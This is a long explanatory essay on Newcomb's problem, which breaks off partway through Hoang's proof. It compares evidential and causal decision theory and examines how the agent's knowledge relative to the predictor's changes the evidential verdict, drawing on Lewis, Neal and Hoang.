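# Newcomb's problem when the predictor knows less than the agent about the agent's choice

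## What is the problem, and which decision rules does it divide?

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. A predictor guesses which of two options an agent will choose and lays out money according to that guess, and then the agent chooses. The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. Neal (2026) writes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that the fifty-seven years of debate since then have not produced a consensus.

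An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor examined the agent and predicted the choice. If it predicted one-boxing, it put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it predicted two-boxing, it left that box empty. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents. The agent knows all of this and knows that the predictor is usually right, but doesn't know what it predicted this time. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the agent cares only about money and values every dollar equally.

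| | Predictor expected one-boxing (opaque box full) | Predictor expected two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### The case for one box and the case for two

Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, about one-boxers and two-boxers alike. Then about ninety of every hundred people who took only the opaque box got $1,000,000, while about ninety of every hundred who took both got $1,000. According to the argument for one-boxing, an agent that wants money and can choose which group to join should join the richer one.

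The argument for two-boxing starts from the table. If the opaque box is full, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it is empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in both cases, so it *dominates* one-boxing, which means it does better in every possible state of the world.

Dominance reasoning is not always reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she may as well not study. Her mistake is to treat passing and failing as though they had nothing to do with studying. Dominance reasoning therefore needs states that are independent of the acts, but independence can be causal or probabilistic. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box are causally independent of the choice, because the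 predictor has already finished its work, but not probabilistically independent of it, because one-boxing is strong evidence of a full box. According to Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the whole dispute is about which kind of independence matters, and each side accuses the other of making something like the student's mistake.

The same textbook gives a further argument for two-boxing. In it, a friend who helped to fill the boxes has promised to signal which option would pay more. The friend will signal "take both" if the opaque box is empty, since $1,000 beats nothing, and also if it is full. The agent therefore knows the advice in advance and can follow it even if no such friend exists. A one-boxer can accept every step and still point out that people who follow the advice mostly leave with $1,000.

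The usual reply is that the winners are richer because the predictor gave them better options. A one-boxer who found the million had, in effect, a choice between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000, and took the smaller sum. Business-class passengers are richer on average than economy passengers, but buying the more expensive ticket doesn't make anyone rich. The two sides agree on every fact in the story, including that one-boxers do better on average. They disagree about whether an agent has reason to do something because of what the act would *indicate*, or only because of what it would *bring about*.

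### Two ways to compute expected utility

Decision theorists turn these two attitudes into rules using expected utility, the average of an act's possible payoffs, each weighted by a probability. The rules differ in which probability they use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by their expected utility conditional on the agent's performing them:

$$\mathrm{edt}(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\, U(a, s)$$

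Here *s* runs over the possible states (box full, box empty), *U*(*a*, *s*) is the utility of doing *a* in state *s*, and *P*(*s* | *a*) is the agent's probability for *s* on the supposition that it does *a*. The formula yields no value for an act that the agent is certain it will not perform, since a conditional probability needs a condition with some chance of being true. With the 90% predictor, and utility in dollars, it gives:

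- edt(one-boxing) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000
- edt(two-boxing) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

EDT favours one-boxing by almost $800,000.

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by the utility they can be expected to cause, holding fixed whatever they cannot affect. Philosophers have written it down in several ways. One standard version is:

$$\mathrm{cdt}(a) = \sum_{k} P(k)\, U(a, k)$$

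Now *k* runs over the ways in which matters outside the agent's influence might stand, and *U*(*a*, *k*) is the utility to expect from *a* if they stand that way. The important change is that *P*(*k*) is unconditional: the same weights apply to every act. In Newcomb's problem *k* is simply whether the opaque box is full. Call the agent's probability for that *q*. Then:

- cdt(one-boxing) = 1,000,000 × *q*
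- cdt(two-boxing) = 1,001,000 × *q* + 1,000 × (1 − *q*) = 1,000,000 × *q* + 1,000

Two-boxing has the higher expected value by exactly $1,000, whatever *q* is. The predictor's accuracy affects the calculation only through *q*. With the 90% predictor, an agent that thinks itself equally likely to take one box or two puts *q* at 0.5, and so values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. An agent nearly sure that it will take both boxes puts *q* close to 0.1, and the values are then about $100,000 and $101,000.

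*Letter to David Lewis*, written in 1972 and published as Stalnaker (1980), gives an early formula of the causal kind. Stalnaker replaced the probability of a state given the act with the probability of the conditional "if I were to do this, that state would obtain". He granted that an act can make a good state more probable without contributing to it, but held that "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" to perform the act. In his view, a rational agent who has taken both boxes should bet that the million is not there, but has no cause for regret, because choosing differently would have changed the fair betting odds and not the contents of the box. The philosopher David Lewis reached the same verdict, and in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981) he charged the evidential rule with "an irrational policy of managing the news".

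### How good does the predictor have to be?

The story usually comes with a near-infallible predictor, but the conflict between the rules needs nothing of the kind. Let the predictor be right with probability *R* whichever act the agent chooses. EDT then favours one-boxing when

$$1{,}000{,}000\,R \;>\; 1{,}001{,}000\,(1-R) + 1{,}000\,R$$

The right-hand side simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000 *R*. The condition is therefore 2,000,000 *R* > 1,001,000, or *R* > 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

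The figure is so low because one-boxing gives up only a certain $1,000, a thousandth of the million. Evidential reasoning favors one-boxing when the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001. At *R* = 0.5005, these probabilities are 0.5005 and 0.4995, a difference of exactly 0.001.

The threshold comes from Lewis (1979), who derived it in a more general form in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. He allowed the predictor's accuracy to differ between one-boxers and two-boxers, averaged the two accuracies, and wrote *r* for the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. EDT favours one-boxing if and only if the average accuracy exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, which is again 0.5005 when *r* = 0.001. If extra money matters less to people the more they have, *r* is larger and the threshold rises slightly.

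Because only the average accuracy matters, some very odd predictors exceed the threshold. For example, a predictor that expects nearly everybody to one-box might be right about 99% of one-boxers and only 2% of two-boxers, for an average of 0.505. EDT values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $981,000, so it still recommends giving up the extra $1,000.

Below the threshold the rules don't conflict, since an agent following either one takes both boxes. Above it, Lewis argued that the agent should still take the thousand, however reliable the predictor is, because taking it doesn't affect whether the agent gets the million.

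Much more ordinary situations also meet this low bar. Lewis's example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two isolated people each do better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both are selfish than if neither is. Suppose each prisoner is offered a thousand dollars, and each gets a million if and only if the *other* turns the thousand down. Each prisoner then faces Newcomb's problem, with the other in the predictor's place. The other prisoner predicts nothing, but Lewis argued that this does not matter as long as the other's choice is evidence about one's own and neither choice influences the other. Even a rather poor likeness between the two prisoners can supply that evidence.

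In a *Newcomb-like problem*, the agent's act is correlated with something the agent cannot influence. Medical versions are common in the literature. In the best known, a gene causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless.

### A rule about procedures

Some one-boxers reject the evidential formula too. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a rule (FDT) under which an agent considers what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output wherever that procedure is run. An accurate predictor works from a model of the agent's procedure, so an agent that supposes its procedure outputs "one box" also supposes that the predictor's model does, and that the box is full. FDT therefore recommends one-boxing in the standard problem. Like CDT, it works by supposing a change and tracing what depends on it, but it counts dependence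 on a shared procedure as well as ordinary causation.

### Dutch books

Intuitions about the boxes have not settled the matter, so philosophers have looked for tests that do not assume an answer. One test, from the theory of belief, uses a *Dutch book*, which is a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent when offered but together lose money whatever happens.

This example takes its figures from *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology. An agent is 51% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 51% confident that it will not. The agent therefore values a ticket that pays $1 if it rains at 51 cents, and values a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry at the same amount. A bookmaker sells the agent both tickets for $1.02. Exactly one will pay, so the agent loses two cents whether or not it rains.

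The two-cent loss is small, and the agent could avoid it by declining to bet. It is still a sign of irrationality because it comes from the agent's own odds, which put a price of $1.02 on two tickets that together guarantee a dollar. The bookmaker needs no inside knowledge of the weather to exploit this. Hájek notes in *Dutch Book Arguments* that the bookmaker in these stories usually knows no more than the agent about how things will turn out, and that the agent could in principle detect the fault by reasoning alone. By contrast, a person who loses a bet to someone better informed may have reasoned perfectly well.

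Two theorems support the test. The first shows that anyone whose betting odds break the laws of probability is open to a Dutch book. The second shows that obeying those laws prevents one, at least for finite sets of bets placed at those odds. The second theorem is as necessary as the first, because a vulnerability that everybody shares would be no reason to change one's beliefs. The argument still has gaps. Hájek points out that it assumes the value of a package of bets is the sum of the values of its parts, which fails when placing one bet is itself evidence about the outcome of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* also includes the objection that odds which permit a sure loss permit a sure gain as well, if someone takes the bets the other way round. The test is much more convincing as a way to expose an inconsistency than as a warning about actual bookmakers.

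A Dutch book is *diachronic* when its bets are made at different times. Suppose an agent is 50% confident of some claim on the supposition that a certain report arrives, but will become 60% confident if it does arrive. Today the agent will sell, for 50 cents, a $1 bet on the claim that is void unless the report arrives. If it arrives, the agent will buy the bet back for 60 cents, losing ten cents whether the claim is true or false. If the agent also buys a bet today that costs two cents and pays ten if the report arrives, the agent loses two cents in every case. Philosophers have since constructed diachronic Dutch books against decision rules, including CDT.

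### Whose accuracy?

The calculations above used two different quantities interchangeably. "Right 90% of the time" describes the *observer's accuracy*, which is how often the predictor is right about people who perform a given act. An onlooker could find it by counting. The evidential formula uses the *agent's accuracy estimate* rather than the track record itself. This estimate is the probability that the agent should give to the prediction being right, given the act and everything else the agent knows. Lewis stated his threshold in terms of the agent's own conditional degrees of belief, so the 0.5005 threshold applies to the agent's estimate, not to the observer's accuracy.

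In the standard problem the two figures are equal only by stipulation. Neal states as one of the puzzle's conditions that nothing the participant knows, not even a headache or a first inclination towards one box, should move the participant's estimate away from the predictor's general accuracy.

That condition fails for an agent who looks into the opaque box and sees the million, even though the predictor's record is as good as before. The probability of a full box is now 1 given either act, so EDT values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,001,000, and recommends two-boxing, as CDT does.

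Most agents cannot see inside the box, but an agent might still know everything the prediction was based on, such as a brain scan, a questionnaire or a history of past choices. Does the 0.5005 rule still hold for that agent?

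## What does it mean for the predictor to know less than the agent?

If *R* stands for the predictor's track record, the 0.5005 rule fails for an agent who already knows everything the prediction is based on. The decision theorist Abram Demski gave the general reason in 2020. An evidential agent can treat something as correlated with its act only if that thing carries more information about the act than the agent already has. Otherwise the agent's own knowledge screens off the correlation. EDT recommends taking one box when the predictor is perfect, because such a predictor has foreseen a choice the agent is still making and so knows more than the agent. A moderately good predictor may know no more than the agent does, and then EDT recommends taking both.

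The predictor knows less than the agent, in the sense that matters here, only if it has no information bearing on the act that the agent lacks. A single relevant fact that only the predictor has can leave the prediction and the act as evidence about each other, even given everything the agent knows. Comparing the total amount each knows doesn't settle whether this is so, because most of the thousands of things an agent knows about itself that no predictor could discover are irrelevant.

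### A proof for the simple case

Let *K* be everything the agent knows just before choosing. Suppose the prediction depends on certain facts about the agent, the predictor's method for turning those facts into a prediction, and noise, such as a coin toss or a misread form. Suppose also that *K* includes the facts and the method, and that the noise is independent of the act given *K*. This means that once *K* is known, learning which act the agent performs doesn't change any probabilities about the noise.

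Given *K*, then, only the noise is left to determine whether the opaque box is full. Since the act is no evidence about the noise, it is no evidence about the box either:

$$P(\text{full} \mid \text{one-boxing}, K) = P(\text{full} \mid \text{two-boxing}, K) = P(\text{full} \mid K) = p$$

The evidential calculation therefore becomes the causal one, with *p* in place of *q*, and two-boxing has the higher expected payoff by $1,000 whatever *p* is. As always with EDT, the agent must assign each act a nonzero probability. Defenders of EDT take the same step in the smoking case with their "tickle defence", in which the agent knows it has an urge to smoke.

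For example, a predictor might ask people to write down what they intend to do, misread one form in ten, and predict that they will do what it thinks they wrote. If nearly everybody does what they said they would, the predictor is right close to 90% of the time. An agent who remembers writing "one box" puts the probability of a full box at 0.9 whatever it does now, so EDT values one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $901,000. For an agent who remembers writing "both boxes", the corresponding values are $100,000 and $101,000.

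Lewis's threshold still applies here if we use the agent's own estimates of the predictor's accuracy. If *p* is the agent's probability that the box is full, the estimate is *p* given one-boxing, since the prediction is then right if the box is full, and 1 − *p* given two-boxing, since it is then right if the box is empty. These average 0.5 for every value of *p*, just below the threshold of 0.5005.

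The assumption about noise can easily fail. If the predictor misread forms because of shaky handwriting, and people with shaky handwriting were more likely to change their minds, the misreadings would carry information about the act. An agent who hadn't noticed this connection would no longer know everything behind the prediction.

### One predictor, two accuracies

Neal gives the observer's accuracy and the agent's accuracy estimate a condition each. Condition (i) concerns an outside observer, who sees the predictor succeed with the same probability *R* among one-boxers and two-boxers:

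$$P_o(\text{correct} \mid \text{one-boxing}) = P_o(\text{correct} \mid \text{two-boxing}) = R$$

Condition (k), the one that rules out an informative headache, concerns a participant with background knowledge *B*:

$$P_s(\text{correct} \mid \text{one-boxing}, B) = P_s(\text{correct} \mid \text{two-boxing}, B) = R$$

A participant can use *R* from the record in the evidential formula only if condition (k) holds, and Neal thinks a realistic story must justify that condition. (He allows a small margin around *R* in both conditions, since nobody would know the accuracy exactly.) Condition (k) is easier to believe when the record is extremely good. Someone facing a 90% predictor might reasonably suspect that she belongs to an unusual tenth of the population for whom its methods don't work, but the same suspicion about a 99.99% predictor would be hard to justify. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal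 modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses the language of causal statistics to separate the two levels, population averages and an agent's own model of them. He complains that decision theorists often call their probabilities subjective without saying how these relate to the facts.

Neal also describes a predictor that somebody could build. It sorts people into categories by ordinary traits, such as place of birth, education or brain volume, and uses the share of people in each category who take one box. His smallest example has two categories. The first contains 80% of the population, and 5% of its members one-box. The second contains the other 20%, and 55% of its members one-box.

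Out of 1,000 participants, 800 are in the first category, of whom 40 take one box and 760 take two. The other 200 divide into 110 one-boxers and 90 two-boxers. If the predictor expected the majority choice in each category, it would correctly predict 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89%). To make the two figures equal, it has to randomise for people in the first category, filling the box with probability 0.139, and always fill it for people in the second. It then correctly predicts 77% of each group, the best equal accuracy these categories allow.

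Consider a participant who knows all of these figures but not her own category, as could easily happen if the categories depended on brain volume or a gene variant rather than age. She regards herself as typical of whichever category she is in, so her act is evidence about which one that is. The probability that she is in the second category rises from 0.2 to 110/150, or 0.733, given that she one-boxes, and falls to 90/850, or 0.106, given that she two-boxes. Weighting the two filling rates by these probabilities gives a 0.77 chance of a full box if she one-boxes and 0.23 if she two-boxes. Condition (k) holds, and EDT recommends one box by a wide margin.

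Suppose the agent learns that she is in the first category. Her act was evidence about what is in the box only because it was evidence about her category, so now that she knows her category, her act is no longer evidence about the box.

| What the participant knows about her category | Chance of a full box if she one-boxes | Chance of a full box if she two-boxes | edt(one-boxing) | edt(two-boxing) |
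|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the population shares | 0.770 | 0.230 | $770,000 | $231,000 |
| She is in the first | 0.139 | 0.139 | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| She is in the second | 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

The predictor, the filling rates and the 77% record are the same in all three rows, but the evidential verdict in the first row is the opposite of that in the other two.

This is awkward for EDT, because the participant knows in advance that she would take both boxes whichever category she turned out to be in. Neal recounts the philosopher Pollock's argument that, if the predictor relies on a gene, an untested person should two-box because anyone who took a genetic test would two-box on either result. The philosopher Arif Ahmed replies that tested and untested people face different problems, because before the test the act is a symptom of what is in the box, and afterwards it isn't.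 Insisting that this difference can't matter assumes that EDT is wrong.

Ahmed's reply is consistent, but it implies that under EDT the participant should refuse to learn her category even when the information is free. On the table's figures, if she learns her category and then takes both boxes, she can expect 0.8 × $140,000 + 0.2 × $1,001,000, or $312,200, assuming that the decision to find out is not itself evidence about her category. If she stays ignorant and one-boxes, the evidential value is $770,000. Under EDT, she should therefore be willing to pay up to $457,800 to avoid finding out.

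### Knowing the category but not the statistics

Real participants would usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Neal lists what they might know: the categories, the population shares, their own category, the one-boxing rate in each category, and the probability with which the predictor fills the box for each. Condition (k) fails if a participant knows the categories, her own category and the probabilities of filling the box. If she doesn't know those probabilities, she may know exactly what the predictor knows about *her* but not what it knows about people like her.

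In that case her own choice is a sample of one from her category. If she takes one box, she should think it somewhat more likely that others in the category do so too, and hence that the predictor expected it of her. To see how strong this evidence is, Neal starts with a participant who thinks every one-boxing rate from 0 to 1 equally likely in each of two categories. She then learns that the predictor's accuracy is 0.7 and discards every pair of rates that would make this impossible. Finally she updates on her own act. These are her estimates of the probability that the prediction was right:

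| Population shares of the two categories | Estimate if she knows she is in the first | Estimate if she knows she is in the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.727 | 0.660 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.717 | 0.631 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.704 | 0.620 |

Each estimate is the same for one-boxing and two-boxing, to within simulation error. With equal shares, nothing distinguishes the two categories, so the agent's estimate stays at 0.7 when she learns which one she is in. With unequal shares, members of the smaller category should trust the record less, because a predictor can do badly on a small group and still have a good overall record. Even the lowest estimate in the table, 0.62, gives EDT values of $620,000 for one-boxing and $381,000 for two-boxing, so EDT still recommends one-boxing.

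The estimates can move much further if the participant starts with opinions about how people choose. In Neal's most uneven example, the participant expects both categories to lean towards two boxes, but to different degrees, and knows that she is in the smaller category, which has a fifth of the population. Her accuracy estimate is then 0.769 given one-boxing and only 0.287 given two-boxing, so condition (k) clearly fails. But the average is 0.528, still above Lewis's threshold, and one-boxing still has the higher expected value under EDT, at $769,000 to $714,000. A failure of condition (k) means that the participant can't use the record as it stands, but it doesn't by itself make two-boxing the better choice under EDT.

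If the agent had good enough statistics about people in her category, her own choice would stop mattering as evidence about the box. Suppose that the predictor knows the true one-boxing rate in her category and fills the box with exactly that probability. The agent begins by treating every rate as equally likely, then watches *n* other members of her category choose. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a full box given one-boxing exceeds the probability given two-boxing by 1/(*n* + 3). This gap is a third with no observations and a hundredth with 97. EDT favours one-boxing only if the gap is more than 0.001, so she would have to watch nearly a thousand people before EDT stopped favouring it. Her choice can therefore matter even when the predictor knows only slightly more than she does, and Hoang has a theorem about how much more the predictor must know.

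A participant can have private knowledge about herself and still have reason to one-box under EDT. She knows whether she has read Nozick's paper and whether she has developed a headache while deliberating, and the predictor may know neither. Neal models this by adding a second pair of groups, visible only to the participant. If the groups are equal in size and she has no idea how either tends to choose, her estimate stays at 0.7. If she belongs to a private group containing only a fifth of the population, it drops to about 0.56, which still favors one-boxing under EDT. Although she knows more about herself than the predictor does, she doesn't know how people like her choose. A participant who has thought of what seems a brilliant new argument for two-boxing might trust the record even less, since she may doubt that anything about her category could have revealed it. Neal suggests that the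 predictor could guard against this by keeping its categories secret, or by making them so narrow that "unusual" traits are common within them.

In a psychological experiment close to this arrangement, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992) had 40 people answer a long series of questions about prisoner's dilemmas, then told them that a computer program had used those answers to predict their choice in a small Newcomb problem. The program was fictitious. The participants had supplied every fact it supposedly used, but they had no idea which patterns of answers went with which choice. Sixty-five percent of them took one box.

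In the most extreme case the predictor never examines the participant at all. Neal calls it an *impersonal* Newcomb problem. The predictor finds out whether most people in a population one-box, and fills everyone's box if they do and nobody's if they don't. Participants learn only that the share of one-boxers is either 0.8 or 0.2. A participant who thinks these equally likely, and herself typical, should reason that if she one-boxes, the probability that the majority does so is

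$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

The same holds for two-boxing. Her accuracy estimate is therefore 0.8 for either act, and EDT favours one box by $800,000 to $201,000. An observer, however, would find that the predictor is right about everyone who makes the majority choice and wrong about everyone else. Condition (k) holds here without condition (i). The predictor knows almost nothing about her in the ordinary sense, but unlike her, it knows how most people choose, which is relevant to her own choice.

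### When the participant can work out the prediction

The opposite case appears, apparently by accident, in a story meant to make two-boxers look foolish. *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger, 2019) describes a game show in which an oracle called Cassandra interviews the contestants and predicts their choices with 99% accuracy. A working parent takes one box and wins the million while the philosophy students in the audience scoff. The next contestant is a philosophy graduate student, and Cassandra asked her only whether she was one. She takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty, and leaves with $1,000, muttering that she would have got nothing if she had taken only the opaque box.

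Neal points out that she is right. She knows the one fact that Cassandra used, and she knows, at least from the scoffing, that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes. She can therefore work out before choosing that the opaque box is almost certainly empty, which puts her close to the position of someone who can see into it. If she thinks the box has a 1% chance of being full whatever she does, the expected value under EDT is $10,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

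Viger and colleagues defend one-boxing on the ground that a rational person's states of mind hang together over time. On their account, Cassandra detects in the interview the same psychology that later produces the choice. The two are connected like the halves of a golf swing, where a player who plans to stop short after hitting the ball will hit it badly. This argument may work for a predictor that reads character, but it doesn't fit their own story, in which Cassandra detected only that the student was enrolled in philosophy. Had the student's psychology led her to take one box, Cassandra would have made one of her rare mistakes and the student would have gone home with nothing.

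Neal repairs the story by making the student a newcomer who has just left a career in military intelligence and has never heard her classmates' views. If she thinks she is a typical philosophy student, her own choice is evidence of theirs, and so of the prediction. If she thinks her background sets her apart, she may conclude that Cassandra's 99% record comes from students unlike her. EDT could then recommend different choices to two newcomers who have the same history and face the same oracle but disagree about how typical they are.

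An agent can also infer the prediction from its own plans. Neal imagines a population in which everyone chooses by a random device. Half set the device to one-box with probability 0.8, and the other half set it to one-box with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart but can't foresee what any device will produce. It fills the box only for the first group, so it predicts correctly for 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers.

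A participant who has settled on 0.8 knows that her box is full, so the prediction is certain to be right if she one-boxes and wrong if she two-boxes. Before the device runs, she is 80% confident that the prediction is correct, as the record suggests, but that overall figure is the wrong one for choosing between the acts. EDT now values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,001,000. Neither she nor the predictor knows what the device will produce, so the correlation can be screened off even when the predictor knows as much as the agent about the coming choice.

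EDT's recommendation changes once she has set the device. While she is still deciding on a setting, the setting is evidence about the box. A setting of 0.8 indicates a full box and is worth $1,000,200 on average, whereas 0.2 indicates an empty one and is worth $800. EDT therefore recommends 0.8, but once she has adopted it, EDT recommends ignoring the device and taking both boxes. If participants regularly did that, the settings would no longer predict their choices.

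### When many participants know as much

The trouble is general, because a predictor of this kind relies on statistics about people who may act on what they know. Suppose that half the people in each of Neal's original two categories learn their category and the filling rates, follow EDT, and take both boxes. The one-boxing rates fall from 5% to 2.5% and from 55% to 27.5%. If the predictor fills boxes as before, it is still right about 77% of the remaining one-boxers but only 73% of the two-boxers. It can recover most of its lost accuracy by measuring the rates again and filling boxes in the first category a little less often, which makes it right about 76% of the time for both one-boxers and two-boxers. Even with that accuracy, half of the people who face the predictor know that their own act is no evidence about the box.

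If *everyone* learns this much, the one-boxing rate drops to zero. A predictor that measures the rates again will leave every opaque box empty and always be right, and each participant will collect $1,000. Condition (i) is then vacuous, because there are no one-boxers to predict. Neal excludes such populations from Newcomb's problem and notes that people must rarely get the chance to discover their own category, since otherwise the data behind the predictions would be compromised.

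The same question arises whenever someone applies a past correlation to a new case. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, an online essay posted under the name pallas, considers a study in which carriers of a harmful gene chew gum more often than other people, although the gum does no harm. According to the essay, whether a reader of the study should give up gum depends on what the people in the study knew. If they had never heard of the correlation, their habits are not evidence about someone who abstains because of it, and EDT permits chewing gum. If they knew everything the reader knows and the correlation appeared anyway, the reader is in the same position as they were and should treat the correlation as evidence.

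A commenter on the essay doubts that the second situation could arise, because if many subjects reasoned by EDT or CDT, their choices would no longer depend on the hidden cause and the correlation would disappear. Sjölander reaches the same result in a formal model of a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer. If everyone in the model followed EDT or CDT, and the lesion affected neither their choice of rule nor their beliefs, it would have no effect on who smoked.

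The essay's defender replies that the hidden cause might affect which decision rule people find convincing. Neal builds a smoking case on that assumption. The assumption is strange for a gene or a lesion, but less strange for Newcomb's problem, where everybody has the same information and wants the same money, so a predictor is most likely to pick up differences in how people reason.

Whether a predictor stays accurate when people change how they reason depends on what it measures. Sjölander contrasts a predictor that uses age, sex and education with one that also detects signs of the decision rule itself, for instance in a person's eye movements or neural activity. If somebody taught a whole population to reason differently, only the second could adjust its predictions. He asks whether EDT or CDT would leave that population richer. With the usual payoffs, EDT would do so only if moving everyone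 from CDT to EDT lowered the probability of a two-boxing prediction by more than 0.001. A predictor that used only demographics could be very accurate today and still not change its predictions by that much.

The predictor's stated accuracy also affects people's choices, since they may be less willing to give up $1,000 when they think the predictor is unreliable. A predictor can't just measure one-boxing rates and announce the accuracy they allow, because the announcement may change the rates. It needs a *self-consistent* accuracy, one that people make achievable by how they behave when they believe in it. Neal's solution is to find one through trials. The predictor uses faked evidence to tell a sample of people that its accuracy is *R*, then observes what they choose. If their choices would allow predictions of accuracy *R*, it can start making real predictions, and its claim will be true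 from then on. If not, it tries a lower figure on a new sample.

The answer may not be useful. People told that the predictor's accuracy is 0.7 might behave in ways that limit it to 0.65, people told 0.65 might limit it to 0.6, and so on down to 0.5, where EDT and CDT agree. Neal thinks this is unlikely. A less accurate predictor may well lead more people to two-box, but there is little reason to expect people to become harder to predict.

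In the impersonal problem, suppose the predictor guesses that a share *q* of people will one-box, and tells them that the true share is either *q* or 1 − *q*. If the share who then one-box varies continuously with the guess, some guess must be correct, because a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself always has a fixed point. That guess won't be 0.5 unless people split evenly when they think the predictor is no better than a coin toss, and hardly any of them should one-box in that case.

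The best available evidence on prediction by category is still Shafir and Tversky's experiment. They found a simple rule that would have predicted the choices of 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers from their earlier answers. These figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule to fit the same 40 people. The participants had heard of accuracies of 92% and 83%, so they believed the predictor was much more accurate than this rule.

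## How much more must the predictor know before one-boxing looks better?

With the usual prizes, EDT favours one-boxing when the probability of a full box is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing, because the certain $1,000 is a thousandth of the million. For any small prize *r* and large prize *R* (which no longer stands for the predictor's accuracy), the condition becomes

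$$P(\text{full} \mid \text{one-boxing}) - P(\text{full} \mid \text{two-boxing}) \;>\; \frac{r}{R}$$

The probabilities are the agent's own, given everything it knows just before choosing. The difference on the left is the *gap*. It equals the sum of the agent's two accuracy estimates, minus 1, so the condition is Lewis's threshold in another form. Sjölander derives the same inequality and notes that any predictor better than blind guessing can satisfy it if the large prize is large enough.

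### The gap as a covariance

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in a book chapter called *Decision*, counts two events as positively correlated for a person if that person's probability for both happening is greater than the product of the separate probabilities. The size of the excess is the *covariance*. If *p* is the agent's act credence in one-boxing, the covariance of choice and filling is

$$\mathrm{Cov} = P(\text{full and one-boxing}) - p\,P(\text{full})$$

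The first term is *p* × P(full | one-boxing). In the second, P(full) is an average of the two conditional probabilities, with weights *p* and 1 − *p*. Substituting both and collecting terms gives

$$\mathrm{Cov} = p(1-p)\,\big[P(\text{full} \mid \text{one-boxing}) - P(\text{full} \mid \text{two-boxing})\big]$$

The gap is therefore the covariance divided by *p*(1 − *p*), and EDT favours one-boxing when that ratio exceeds *r*/*R*. The divisor is the variance of the agent's choice, counting one-boxing as 1 and two-boxing as 0. It is 0.25 when the agent is evenly divided and shrinks towards zero as the agent becomes sure of its choice. The covariance must exceed 0.00025 if the agent is evenly divided, but only about 0.00001 if the agent is 99% sure of one-boxing.

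This condition holds for any predictor, because its derivation doesn't depend on how the predictor works. For the same reason, it doesn't determine how much the predictor has to know.

### Hoang's model

*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) describes a predictor that has all the agent's data and possibly more. The predictor starts from the same prior probabilities as the agent and updates them by Bayes' rule to get ω, its probability that the agent will take one box. It then randomly decides whether to fill the opaque box, with probability ω of filling it. If it is 70% confident that the agent will one-box, the box has a 70% chance of being full.

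The agent knows all this but may not know ω. Its uncertainty about the forecast has variance σ². Hoang also assumes that *p* lies strictly between 0 and 1, as EDT always requires. He says the agent "counterfactually prefers" the act with the higher expected reward, but he conditions the expectation on the act, so his rule is EDT.

His Theorem 2 is that the agent prefers one-boxing if and only if

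$$\frac{r}{R} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{p(1-p)}$$

(If the two sides are equal, the acts tie, and Hoang counts a tie as a preference.)

The proof begins with what Hoang calls the argument of authority. If the agent learned that the forecast was *w*, it would adopt *w* as its probability of one-boxing. Many bodies of data could have led the predictor to *w*. Given any one of them, the agent would also arrive at *w*, because it has the same prior as the predictor and the predictor's data include the agent's. If the agent learns only the forecast, its probability is a weighted average of the probabilities it would assign given each of those bodies of data, which is *w* because they all equal *w*.

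The agent's present credence *p* therefore equals its expectation of the forecast, E[ω]. The predictor fills the box with probability ω, so the probability of a full box is also E[ω], which means P(full) = *p*.

Now fix ω. The coin toss is independent of the choice, so the probability that the box is full and the agent one-boxes is ω × ω. Averaged over the possible forecasts, this is E[ω²], which equals *p*² + σ² because a variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. Dividing by *p* gives

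$$P(\text{full} \mid \text{one-boxing}) = p + \frac{\sigma^2}{p}$$

Similarly, the probability that the box is full and the agent two-boxes is ω(1 − ω) for a fixed ω, and *p* − *p*² − σ² on average. Dividing by 1 − *p* gives

$$P(\text{full} \mid \text{two-boxing}) = p - \frac{\sigma^2}{1-p}$$

The last line of Hoang's printed proof of this step (his Lemma 5) mistakenly has 1 in place of the first *p*. With the 1, every two-boxer would be certain to find the box full whenever σ² was zero. The lemma itself states the correct value.

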